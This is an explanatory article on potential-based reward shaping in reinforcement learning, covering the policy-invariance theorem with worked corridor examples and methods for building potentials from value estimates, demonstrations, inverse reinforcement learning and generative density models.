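# Automatically constructing shaping potentials and dense rewards from demonstrations, abstractions and language models

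## What is a shaping potential, and what does it guarantee?

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Designers often give reward only for final success. For example, a robot arm might receive 1 when the peg is in the hole and 0 at every other moment, so the agent controlling it may try for a very long time before it receives any reward. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way. These can backfire, because the agent may collect more reward by pursuing them than by doing the task. A shaping potential, which is a function that scores how good each state of the task is, can prevent this. If the extra reward on every step is the discounted change in that score, the behaviour that was best without the extra reward is still best with it.

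### Rewards, returns and values

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the task's dynamics, a base reward and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The dynamics are the probabilities of reaching each next state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The base reward R(s, a, s′) is the reward for each such step that defines the task, before anything is added to it. A policy is a rule that picks an action, perhaps at random, based on the current state.

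The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of the rewards it collects, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away adds about 0.35 to the return, so discounting favors reaching rewards sooner. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a small grid world that has a single rewarding exit. At γ = 1, every action in every state is worth exactly 1 because the agent can always reach the exit later, so the values don't show which way to move. Shorter routes are worth more when γ is 0.9.

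The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. The optimal value function V* gives the value of each state under an optimal policy, and Q*(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally after that. An agent that knows Q* can act optimally by choosing the action with the largest Q* in each state. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of estimates of Q*. After each step, it moves one entry towards the reward just received plus γ times the largest estimate for the next state.

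A sparse reward is zero on almost every step, and a dense reward gives information on most steps. For example, suppose a corridor has 101 cells and only the last one gives a reward. An agent that starts in the first cell and steps left or right at random, staying put when it walks into the end wall, takes 10,100 steps on average to reach the reward. Until then, a Q-learner that began with a table of zeros learns nothing, because every update is zero. The first arrival changes only the entry for the cell next to the goal, and it takes later visits to update the cells further back.

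### How a plain bonus goes wrong

A shorter version of the corridor has only three places, s0, s1 and the goal. The agent starts in s0 and can move left or right, but moving left from s0 leaves it there. Entering the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so walking straight to the goal, which takes two steps, has a return of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Moving back and forth between s0 and s1 forever has a return of 0.

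Suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.5 for each entry into s1 to encourage progress. Finishing is now worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. Shuttling collects the bonus on the first step, the third, the fifth and so on, for a total of 0.5 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.63. The optimal policy for the new reward therefore never reaches the goal. A bonus below about 0.21 would have kept finishing optimal, but to find that threshold the designer would need to know the values of the competing policies, which the agent is supposed to learn.

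The same thing happens outside toy corridors. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 report of training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for contact with the ball and may learn to touch it, let go and touch it again instead of learning to win the match.

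In each case the agent can earn the bonus on the way in and loses nothing on the way out. A potential charges for the way out. Let Φ assign a number to every state, and let the added reward for a step from s to s′ be

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential-based shaping. In the corridor, suppose Φ(s1) = 0.5 and Φ = 0 in s0 and at the goal. Entering s1 from s0 then earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and leaving s1 in either direction earns −0.5. A round trip from s0 earns 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, so shuttling no longer gains anything. Going from s0 through s1 to the goal earns 0.45 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9, the same as without shaping.

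| | Base reward only | Bonus of 0.5 for entering s1 | Shaping with Φ(s1) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step s0 → s1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Step s1 → s0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Step s1 → goal | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Return of finishing, from s0 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Return of shuttling, from s0 | 0 | 2.63 | 0 |

The term "potential" comes from physics. The work a hiker does against gravity depends only on the starting and ending heights, not on the route.

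### The theorem and its proof

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which Klassen's slides explain, proves that for any MDP and any function Φ from states to real numbers, adding F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the base reward does not change the set of optimal policies. This property is called policy invariance.

The quickest proof adds up the shaping rewards along a trajectory. Write x₀, x₁, x₂, … for the states in the order in which the agent visits them. The discounted sum of shaping rewards is

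[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + γ[γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + γ²[γΦ(x₃) − Φ(x₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(x₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(x₁). The second contributes +γ²Φ(x₂) and the third takes it away again. Every intermediate potential cancels in this way, which is why mathematicians speak of telescoping, and after n steps the sum is

γⁿΦ(xₙ) − Φ(x₀).

If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term goes to zero as n grows, leaving −Φ(x₀), the negative of the starting state's potential. The agent's choices don't affect this value, so shaping changes the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount and preserves the ranking of the policies. This also holds when the dynamics are random, because the terms cancel on every trajectory and therefore on average. In tasks that end after finitely many steps, the first term is zero if the final state has zero potential, as the goal of the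 corridor does.

Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that people sometimes overstate this result by saying that a loop earns no shaping reward. In the corridor, a round trip from s1 earns −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.45 = −0.095, and with Φ(s1) = −0.5 it would earn +0.095. The agent still has no reason to loop, because with the negative potential, shuttling for ever from s1 gains 0.5 in total, while finishing from s1 gains the same 0.5 on top of the reward of 1.

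Klassen's slides give a second proof, which also shows what happens to the values of actions. Q* satisfies the Bellman equation, by which the value of an action equals the expected reward on the next step plus the discounted value of the best action after that:

Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ],

where E is the average over next states s′ and the maximum runs over next actions a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the average and subtract it again within the maximum:

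Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ].

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q* − Φ where the optimal action values should stand. The equation has only one solution, so

Q*shaped(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s).

The subtracted term depends on the state and not on the action, so the best action in s stays the same. In the corridor, going right from s1 has a Q* of 1 and going left has 0.81. Shaping lowers them to 0.5 and 0.31, and the gap stays at 0.19. Klassen notes that the same identity holds for every policy, optimal or not. A policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is therefore nearly optimal for the task. This matters in practice because learning seldom ends exactly at the optimum.

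### What "necessary" means in the theorem

According to its abstract, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) also shows that the potential-based form is necessary for invariance. Any other added reward may lead to suboptimal policies unless one makes further assumptions about the MDP. If F is not the discounted difference of any potential, adding it changes the optimal policies for some choice of dynamics and base reward, but it may still be harmless in a particular task.

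Suppose the agent in the corridor receives a bonus of 0.1 for entering s1. No potential produces this bonus. Staying in s0 earns no bonus, so Φ(s0) must be 0, and the bonus of 0.1 then requires Φ(s1) to be about 0.11. With those values, stepping back to s0 would carry a penalty of about 0.11, but this bonus scheme has no such penalty. The optimal policy is still unchanged, because finishing is worth 1.0 and shuttling between s0 and s1 only 0.53. If the goal were ten steps from s0, however, finishing would be worth only about 0.49 and shuttling would be better. Shuttling would also be better in the original corridor if the goal reward were cut to 0.1, because finishing would then be worth 0.19. A designer who uses potential-based shaping does not need to check the dynamics or the goal reward for such problems.

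Partial knowledge of the dynamics usually doesn't give a designer any other safe way to add to the reward. The 1999 proof allows for a step from any state to any other, but the designer of a grid world at least knows that the agent cannot jump across the map. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, represent this kind of knowledge as a list of the steps that might be possible, with all others ruled out. They require that whenever two different states could follow a state s, the list lets one action lead to the first and a different action lead to the second. Under that condition, in tasks that never end and have γ below 1, they show that shaping by a bounded potential is still the only addition that is safe for every base reward and all dynamics consistent with the list.

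For a specific, known task, the set of reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies is larger than the set of potential differences. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterised this larger set in full, and the harmless bonus of 0.1 belongs to it. So other shaping rewards can be correct despite the necessity half, but anyone who uses one has to justify it with an argument about the task, which the potential-based form doesn't need.

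### Shaping as a first guess at the values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for agents that keep their Q-values in a table, shaping has the same effect on learning as adding the potential Φ(s) to the initial Q-values, though it cannot change which policy is best. One Q-learner starts from some table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward, while another starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping reward. If both learn from the same sequence of experiences, every update changes both tables by the same amount.

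The corridor example illustrates this. Suppose Q₀ is zero everywhere, the learning rate is 0.5, and the agent steps from s0 to s1. The shaped learner receives a reward of 0.45 and values the next state at 0, so its Q-value for going right from s0 rises by 0.225. The unshaped learner receives no reward but already values the next state at 0.5, or 0.45 after discounting, so its Q-value also rises by 0.225. If the agent then steps back to s0, both learners lower their Q-values for going left from s1 by 0.149.

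Wiewiora's proof is an induction on this observation. Since the two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state, the learners also behave alike if they choose actions by the differences between Q-values. The usual rules do this, whether they always take the best action, take it most of the time and a random one otherwise, or choose at random with odds that depend on those differences. Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa and other algorithms related to Q-learning. Bahrpeyma warns against applying it to neural networks or to rules that depend on the absolute level of the values. The warning seems right, since the proof relies on each table entry being updated separately.

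A potential is therefore an initial estimate of state values, which experience then corrects. For small discrete tasks, Wiewiora advises initializing the value table with Φ and leaving the reward unchanged. Shaping remains useful in continuous state spaces, where the agent has no such table to initialize.

A bad first guess can slow learning. Wiewiora draws on earlier work by Koenig and Simmons on tasks where the agent has to find a goal. If the initial values are below the true ones, the agent may take time exponential in the size of the task to first reach the goal. In a deterministic task, optimistic initial values keep that time polynomial. According to course slides from Brown University (2024), a terrible potential wastes exploration and slows convergence but doesn't change the optimal policy.

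Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2014), in *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this kind of damage on the mountain car, a standard test problem. An underpowered car sits in a valley and has to back up one slope to gather speed for the other, with a reward of −1 per time step. One of their potentials rewards progress to the right, towards the goal. They describe it as deliberately flawed, because the car must first move away from the goal. It still helped in the first fifth of training, with an average score of −379 against −785 without shaping. In the last fifth it did worse, averaging −290 against −185 without shaping. A potential based on the car's speed helped most. The agent acted at random throughout training, so these gaps reflect only how fast information about value spread. They might be larger or smaller for an agent that also used its shaped values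 to explore. Each run lasted 100 episodes, and the guarantee about the eventual optimum did not prevent the flawed potential from hurting performance within that span.

### Where a potential comes from

The theorem holds for any Φ, so it doesn't help a designer choose one. Ng and colleagues described ways to build potentials from distances and subgoals, and the grid-world experiments in Klassen's slides show how much a designer has to know to use them. In one experiment, the agent's moves succeed with probability 0.8 and otherwise go in a random direction, and each step gives a reward of −1. The potential is minus the number of grid steps to the goal, divided by 0.8, which estimates V*, the natural ideal for a potential. To write it down, the designer must know where the goal is, how to measure distance given the possible moves, and how often actions fail. If the robot relies on camera images,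 the designer may know none of these things.

Researchers have looked for the missing knowledge in three places. The first is demonstrations, recordings of a person or program doing the task, from which a method can estimate which states lie on the way to success. The second is abstraction, where the method solves a simplified version of the task, in which each state stands for many states of the original, and uses the resulting values as potentials. The third is a language model, or a vision-language model, which also takes images. These models have learned a lot about how tasks are done and can judge from a description or picture how far along the agent is.

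Language models can also produce the whole reward. In Eureka, the best-known system of this kind, the model writes a program that computes the reward from the state of the environment. Bahrpeyma distinguishes the two uses by what happens to the base reward. If a method adds a potential difference to it, the 1999 theorem applies, however poor the model's judgement, so long as the potential stays fixed during learning and is zero where episodes end. The theorem does not apply when a generated reward replaces the base reward, because the agent no longer trains on the base reward. In a middle case, the designer keeps the base reward and adds the model's score to it directly. For example, if a language model rates s1 in the corridor at 0.5, an agent that receives this rating as a reward on each visit shuttles back and forth for ever, whereas it would walk to the goal if the rating were used as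 a potential.

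## What should a constructed potential look like?

The natural target for a constructed potential is the optimal value function V*. In the corridor, V* is 0.9 in s0 and 1 in s1, and the terminal potential at the goal is 0. If Φ = V*, stepping from s0 to s1 earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and stepping from s1 to the goal earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Stepping back from s1 to s0 earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19, and walking into the wall in s0 earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09. An agent that considers only its next reward would therefore walk straight to the goal.

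Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, prove that this holds in any MDP. With Φ = V*, the expected shaped reward for taking action a in state s is

E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′) ] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

which is zero for an optimal action and negative for every other. The agent can spot a mistake at once instead of many steps later. If the dynamics are random, this is true only on average, since a good action can have an unlucky outcome.

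Zou and colleagues conclude that V* is the optimal potential for learning efficiency, but their proof covers only the rewards. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that learning speed also depends on the agent's initial Q-values. In its experiments with Q-learning on a 25-by-25 grid with Φ = V*, agents that started with every Q-value at 1 or at −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. When the values start at 1, even optimal actions turn out worse than the starting value, so the agent has to try everything. When they start at −1, a wrong action can turn out better than the starting value, and the agent may keep choosing it. Starting at zero worked much better, although untried actions still tied with the optimal ones. Starting at −0.01 broke those ties.

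### Learning the potential on related tasks

A designer rarely has V*, since it is what the agent is supposed to find. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) therefore treats a potential built from the true value function as a model of what a good signal would look like, and claims no formal guarantee from it.

Zou and colleagues estimate V* from other tasks in a family with the same state space, such as balancing poles of different lengths on a moving cart. They train one neural network to predict Q-values for many tasks from the family. The network outputs a value for the state, which serves as the potential, and an advantage for each action, which measures how far the action falls short of the best one. In each round of training, they train copies of the network for one step on each of several sampled tasks, then move the original network's Q-values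 towards those of the copies. On a new task, the network's state values should already be close to V*.

For the pole tasks, they trained the network for 500 rounds of ten tasks each, then gave its potential, unchanged, to new agents that started from random weights. These agents reached the maximum score of 200 much faster than agents without shaping. The potential came from tasks with two possible pushes, left and right. Because it depends only on the state, it could also be used when the agent could choose any amount of force, and it sped up learning there too. The same method sped up learning on unseen grid mazes after training on 4,000 maps with random obstacles. However, the method requires so much earlier training that it is worthwhile only if the designer has many similar tasks to solve.

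### When the potential only approximates V*

Most constructed potentials will be wrong in some states. The 1999 theorem still guarantees that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but as Bahrpeyma notes, such guarantees make shaping safe without ensuring that it helps.

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ordinary shaping wastes even a perfect potential. V* already accounts for the distant future, yet the learner keeps exploring to work out long-term consequences for itself. Their method, HuRL, shortens the problem as well. Given a guess h at V* and a number λ between 0 and 1, the agent trains on the reward

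R(s, a, s′) + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

with the discount factor λγ. At λ = 1 this is the original task. At λ = 0 the agent considers only the next step, and h stands in for everything after it. In the corridor with h = V* and λ = 0, going right from s1 is worth 1 and going left is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the short-sighted choice is correct. HuRL raises λ towards 1 during training. Policy invariance does not hold while λ is below 1, because the agent is solving a different problem.

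They split the return that a policy loses, compared with an optimal one, into two parts. The regret is the loss from solving the shortened problem imperfectly, and the bias is the loss from solving that problem instead of the real one. If h is within ε of V* in every state, perhaps after adding a constant to h, then

bias ≤ ε(1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)².

The result is a loose worst-case bound that assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and a task without a time limit. At γ = 0.9 and λ = 0 it equals 100ε, so an error of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 1, more than the corridor's whole return of 0.9.

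A second result requires less of h. Cheng and colleagues call h improvable if looking one step ahead never lowers the estimate, meaning that in every state some action satisfies R + γh(s′) ≥ h(s) on average. The values of any fixed policy have this property. If h is improvable, the bias depends only on how far h underestimates V* on the states that an optimal policy visits, so h can be much too low elsewhere. In a ten-state chain, the values of a random policy made a better h than those of a short-sighted policy, even though the random policy earned less from the starting state. The random policy's values rose and fell in the same places as V*.

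In simulated robot tasks, HuRL learned faster than its base algorithm, soft actor-critic, while adding plain potential-based shaping made soft actor-critic perform worse. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to shaping changing the scale of the rewards, to which the algorithm is sensitive, and not shortening the horizon. They tuned the schedule for λ on each task but do not describe tuning the scale of the potential, so the comparison may be unfair to plain shaping.

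*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) studies how much experience a rough guess Ṽ of the optimal value V* could save. It assumes a factor β ≥ 1 such that V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) in every state. Its algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, scales that bonus by Ṽ instead of the episode length H, and caps value estimates at βṼ.

This lets the agent give up on whole regions. Suppose that even with the optimistic value βṼ for the next state, an action falls short of V*(s) by Δ. The agent stops choosing it after on the order of (βṼmax/Δ)² tries, where Ṽmax is the largest guess. It then also stops visiting any state that it can reach only through such actions. Over T episodes, the total return lost has a bound whose leading term is, apart from logarithms,

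HβṼmax √(NAT),

where N is the number of states that remain and A is the number of actions. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle and the goal is at one end, a good guess could halve N.

Gupta and colleagues tested this in small mazes, with guesses made by multiplying V* by random factors. Moderate errors, with β at 1.2 or 1.5, made little difference, but very large ones slowed learning. The gains were greatest where half the maze was irrelevant, and smaller in a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. UCBVI-Shaped never adds a potential difference to the reward, so its bound does not apply directly to potential-based shaping.

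Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, do use potential differences. They say theirs is the first regret bound for such shaping that depends on the gaps in value between actions and covers agents that explore without a model of the task. Their potential is an upper bound on V*, computed from recordings of another agent. They need an upper bound because direct estimates can even rank states in the wrong order. In their example, a walking robot's state is worth 5.5 when it is stable and 5.0 when it is unstable. The recorded demonstrators could sense which step size would restore balance, but the learner can't. Data from a demonstrator that always chose the correct step give both states a value of 10, so stability seems not to matter. Data from one that always chose the wrong step give −42 for stable and −23 for unstable, and a potential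 with those values would penalize the robot for regaining its balance.

To avoid this, Li and colleagues weight the estimate for each action by how often the demonstrator chose that action. They give the remaining weight to the largest possible reward plus the best possible next value. If they have recordings from several demonstrators, they take the lowest resulting bound.

These two exploration methods need guesses that err on the high side, whereas HuRL works best with low ones. UCBVI-Shaped uses the guess to decide which actions to abandon, so an underestimate can eliminate the best one. HuRL substitutes the guess for future rewards, so an overestimate attracts the agent to poor states. A designer therefore has to know the learning algorithm before deciding which kind of error is safer.

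### Scale and offset

A potential can rank the states correctly and still give misleading immediate rewards. If Φ is ten times V* in the corridor, then Φ(s0) = 9 and Φ(s1) = 10. Entering the goal from s1 now earns 1 − 10 = −9, while stepping back to s0 earns 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9. The optimal policy still enters the goal, because stepping back only postpones the larger penalty, but the immediate reward favors stepping back. Cheng and colleagues write that only the relative ordering of states matters for h, but their theorem covers adding a constant, not multiplying by a constant.

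Müller and Kudenko derive limits on the scale from the first update that a Q-learner makes. If every Q-value starts at Q₀, the first update raises the value of an action only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. Steps to a higher potential should clear this threshold, and steps to a lower potential should not. Entering the goal should clear it, but ending the episode anywhere else should not. The terminal potential is zero, so the step into the goal earns the goal reward minus Φ(s). Together, these last two conditions require

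r − (1 − γ)Q₀ < Φ(s) < r_goal − (1 − γ)Q₀,

where r is the base reward on ordinary steps and r_goal is the reward for reaching the goal. With a goal reward of 1, no other rewards and Q₀ = 0, the potential has to stay between 0 and 1. If it rises above the goal reward, the agent's first success registers as a loss.

The offset matters too. Adding a constant c to every non-terminal potential adds (γ − 1)c to the reward for each non-terminal step and −c to the reward for the step that ends the episode. In the corridor with c = 1, these changes are −0.1 and −1. This lowers the discounted return from s0 by 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1 for walking to the goal and by 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1 for shuttling forever. The reduction is the same for every policy, so the optimal policies don't change.

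Müller and Kudenko use this freedom to cancel a constant base reward. Many tasks give −1 per step to encourage speed, which can outweigh the shaping reward and make every action look bad at first. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential adds b to the reward at each non-terminal step. They recommend b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where Q₀ is the initial Q-value and r is the base reward, so b = 1 when r = −1 and Q₀ = 0. In a grid world with reward only at the goal, they tried three initial Q-values and several offsets, and only the matching offset led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. The approach also helped a neural-network learner on the mountain car task, with a potential based on speed. The learner solved that task reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1, and b = 1 gave the best policies.

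The correction causes a problem when episodes end. At γ = 0.95, setting b = 1 lowers every non-terminal potential by 20, so ending the episode in any state earns about 20 extra. Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero when time ran out. In the grid world with a reward of −1 per step, some runs kept returning to the square where an earlier episode had timed out.

Discounting causes a further problem when progress comes in small steps. If Φ is positive, an improvement smaller than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ receives a negative shaping reward. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the potential rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 200 steps. Each correct step adds 0.005 to the potential, and from about halfway the shaping reward for a correct step is negative. Müller and Kudenko therefore use potentials that grow exponentially. V* has this shape in a deterministic task whose only reward is at the goal, since each step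 closer multiplies the value by 1/γ.

### The same optimal policy, but different learning

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested how much the choice of potential matters when the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Both tasks use a 9-by-9 grid with a barrier that has a single gap. The barrier is a wall in one task and lava in the other, and lava ends the episode without reward. The agent has no memory and sees a patch of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 squares. It learns with PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy network directly. They preregistered the main comparisons and ran 160 training runs of three million steps, ten for each condition.

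They compared two potentials, both −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. One is proportional to the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other to the length of the shortest path around obstacles. Their main measure was the area under the success curve, which is 1 if the agent succeeds throughout training and 0 if it never does. The averages were:

| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
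|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

On the lava task, agents without shaping failed mainly because they couldn't find the gap. Only the shortest-path potential helped, because it leads agents to the gap, while the straight-line potential may lead them to the lava. The shortest-path potential's advantage over no shaping was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). On the wall task, agents without shaping already did well, so a potential could not improve their performance much.

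A third kind of reward used the same straight-line distance but, like the plain bonus in the corridor, did not penalize moving away from the goal. In 20 runs with this reward, no agent learned either task, and the trained agents went round in loops.

Shaping also made the agents die more often early on. With the larger view, 22.5% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava without shaping, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line one. Both potentials are negative until the episode ends, when they become zero, even in lava. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava therefore earns about +0.5 from the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earns about +0.12. Over a whole episode, dying and succeeding earn the same discounted shaping reward, so lava is never optimal, but the extra deaths before the agent learns this would matter on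 a real robot.

The low score in the bottom right of the table comes from three runs out of ten that never learned and went round in loops. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected the offset, because a negative potential gives a small bonus on every step, even for standing still. They added 1 to the potential to turn this bonus into a penalty, but two of ten runs still failed. The cause remains unknown, though they suggest that the small view may make the shaped values hard to learn, or that PPO's automatic rescaling of rewards may interfere. The study covers two small tasks and one PPO configuration, so the effects may differ in size in other settings.

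### Judging a constructed potential

A constructed potential can order states poorly, have the wrong scale or offset, cover too few states, or require too many resources. Scale and offset are the easiest to fix, because the designer can multiply the potential by one number and add another. The goal reward, the usual reward per step and the learner's starting values can guide the choice of these numbers.

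Such adjustments cannot correct the ordering of states. If the potential ranks a dead end above the detour that leads to the goal, it will still do so after rescaling. Coverage, the set of states where the potential is informative, is equally hard to fix afterwards. The states on good routes matter most, but an untrained agent spends much of its time elsewhere, and a misleading value there can delay it for a long time. Ordering and coverage therefore depend on the source of the knowledge.

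A potential should be judged partly by everything the designer needs before the agent can start. The shortest-path potential needs a complete map, and the potential of Zou and colleagues needs a family of training tasks. Computing V* exactly would usually take as much work as solving the task. A potential with some errors that is easier to build is worth constructing if it saves more experience than it took to build.

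## How is a potential built from demonstrations?

A recorded demonstration is often easier to get than the complete map or the family of training tasks that other potentials need. An agent that imitated the recording would copy the demonstrator's mistakes. If a designer turns the recording into a potential instead, it only guides the agent's exploration, and the base reward still determines which policy is best. So in principle the demonstrator can be a clumsy human, a half-trained agent or a figure in a video.

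### Similarity to what the demonstrator did

The most direct construction gives a high potential to doing what the demonstrator did in a similar state. Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, first rescale every state variable to run from 0 to 1. To score an action a in state s, they look through the recording for states s_d in which the demonstrator chose a, and keep the best match:

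Φ(s, a) = max exp( −|s − s_d|² / 2σ ).

Here |s − s_d| is the straight-line distance between the two states, and σ sets how far each recorded state's influence extends. The potential is 1 for a state and action in the recording and falls towards 0 with distance. An action the demonstrator never chose has a potential of 0 in every state.

Suppose the position of a cart is the only state variable, and the demonstrator pushed left at 0.4 and right at 0.9. For an agent at 0.5 with σ = 0.2, pushing left has a potential of exp(−0.1² / 0.4) = 0.98 and pushing right has exp(−0.4² / 0.4) = 0.67. With σ = 0.01, the potentials are 0.61 and 0.0003. A small σ separates the actions more clearly, but it makes the potential almost zero in states far from the demonstrated ones.

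This potential depends on the action, so the shaping reward becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), and the agent needs a correction when it chooses actions to keep the optimal policies the same. Brys and colleagues also used Φ as the initial table of Q-values. They used both shaping and initialization in a pole-balancing task, but only initialization in a version of the video game Super Mario, where it worked better.

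In the pole-balancing task, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The demonstrator was a near-optimal agent that made 5% of its moves at random. Given a 128-step recording, the shaped agent learned much faster than plain Q-learning. It also beat HAT, an earlier method that trains a decision tree to imitate the demonstrator and raises the initial Q-values of the actions the tree picks. The tree needed far more data to pick sensible actions, whereas the similarity potential can convey a good policy for this task with two well-chosen samples. In Mario, with a recording of a single game, the similarity potential matched or beat both Q-learning and HAT.

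### The reward behind the behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to search for a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour would be a good way to earn reward. *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Suay, Brys and colleagues, 2016) uses a version that does not require a model of the environment's dynamics. The designer supplies features f₁(s), f₂(s) and so on, such as the agent's coordinates, and the algorithm finds a weight for each. The inferred reward is the weighted sum of the features.

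They tried two ways of turning the inferred reward into a potential. The first uses it directly as a fixed potential Φ(s). In the second, the agent learns an additional table of action values during training, with the negative of the inferred reward as the reward for that table. The table then serves as a dynamic potential. Once it has converged, the shaping reward on each step equals the inferred reward on average, whereas the fixed potential gives the agent the discounted difference in inferred reward between successive states.

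They tested each one in a maze and in Mario. For the maze, the first author recorded ten slightly roundabout routes of 328 to 353 steps. For Mario, they recorded ten games by a human who averaged 1,224 points. Each agent trained for 150 episodes in the maze and 20,000 in Mario. Most steps in the maze lost the agent 1 point.

| Method | Maze, total reward | Mario, final score | Mario, total points |
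|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | −152,000 | 1,410 | 20.1 million |
| HAT | −150,000 | 867 | 13.3 million |
| Similarity potential | −160,000 | 1,268 | 22.3 million |
| Inferred reward, fixed potential | −94,000 | 1,432 | 22.3 million |
| Inferred reward, dynamic potential | −114,000 | 1,399 | 25.7 million |

Both versions learned faster than the agent without demonstrations, but neither had a significantly better final score. In Mario, the agent with the dynamic potential reached the demonstrator's level after about 4,000 episodes, compared with 11,000 without demonstrations. Longer recordings increased the total reward but not the final score. In the maze, the agent with the fixed potential had the worst first episode (−7,973, against −3,730 without demonstrations) but was the first to overtake the demonstrator.

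Suay and colleagues expected inferred rewards to handle several recordings better than the similarity potential, since the demonstrator may act differently in the same state each time. The similarity potential treats every recorded action as advice, while an inferred reward summarizes all the recordings in a single set of weights. *Reward Shaping by Demonstration* (Suay, Brys and colleagues, 2015), an earlier comparison on three small control tasks, also found that similarity captured local detail well and that inferred rewards could be more robust to bad demonstrations.

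However, demonstrations cannot fully determine the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that adding a potential-based term to the inferred reward leaves its fit to the demonstrations unchanged. This is harmless if the agent trains on the inferred reward, because the extra term does not change the best behaviour. But if the designer uses the inferred reward as a potential, two rewards that fit equally well may rank the states differently, and which ranking the agent gets depends on the features and the algorithm.

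A reward also differs from V* because it scores one moment, while V* includes everything that follows. An inferred reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else could be exactly right as a reward, but as a potential it would be flat until the goal. The fixed version works only when the features make the inferred reward rise on the way to the goal.

### Density: how typical the behaviour is

Another way to use the recording is to fit a generative model, which learns the distribution of the data. States and actions that the demonstrator was likely to produce then get a high potential. Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti (2020), in *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models*, developed this for robot arms, whose states and actions together can take about 30 numbers to describe. Their first model is a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns random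 noise into realistic data through reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, the network can compute the probability density p(s, a) of any state and action. The potential is

Φ(s, a) = c log( p(s, a) + ε ),

where c sets the scale and the small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite.

Far from the data, the logarithm of the similarity changes much more than the similarity itself. In the cart example with σ = 0.01, moving from a distance of 0.5 to 0.4 from the nearest demonstrated push raises the similarity by only 0.0003, but raises its logarithm from −12.5 to −8. A log-density potential can therefore guide an agent that is far from the recording, although the potential becomes flat where the density is well below ε.

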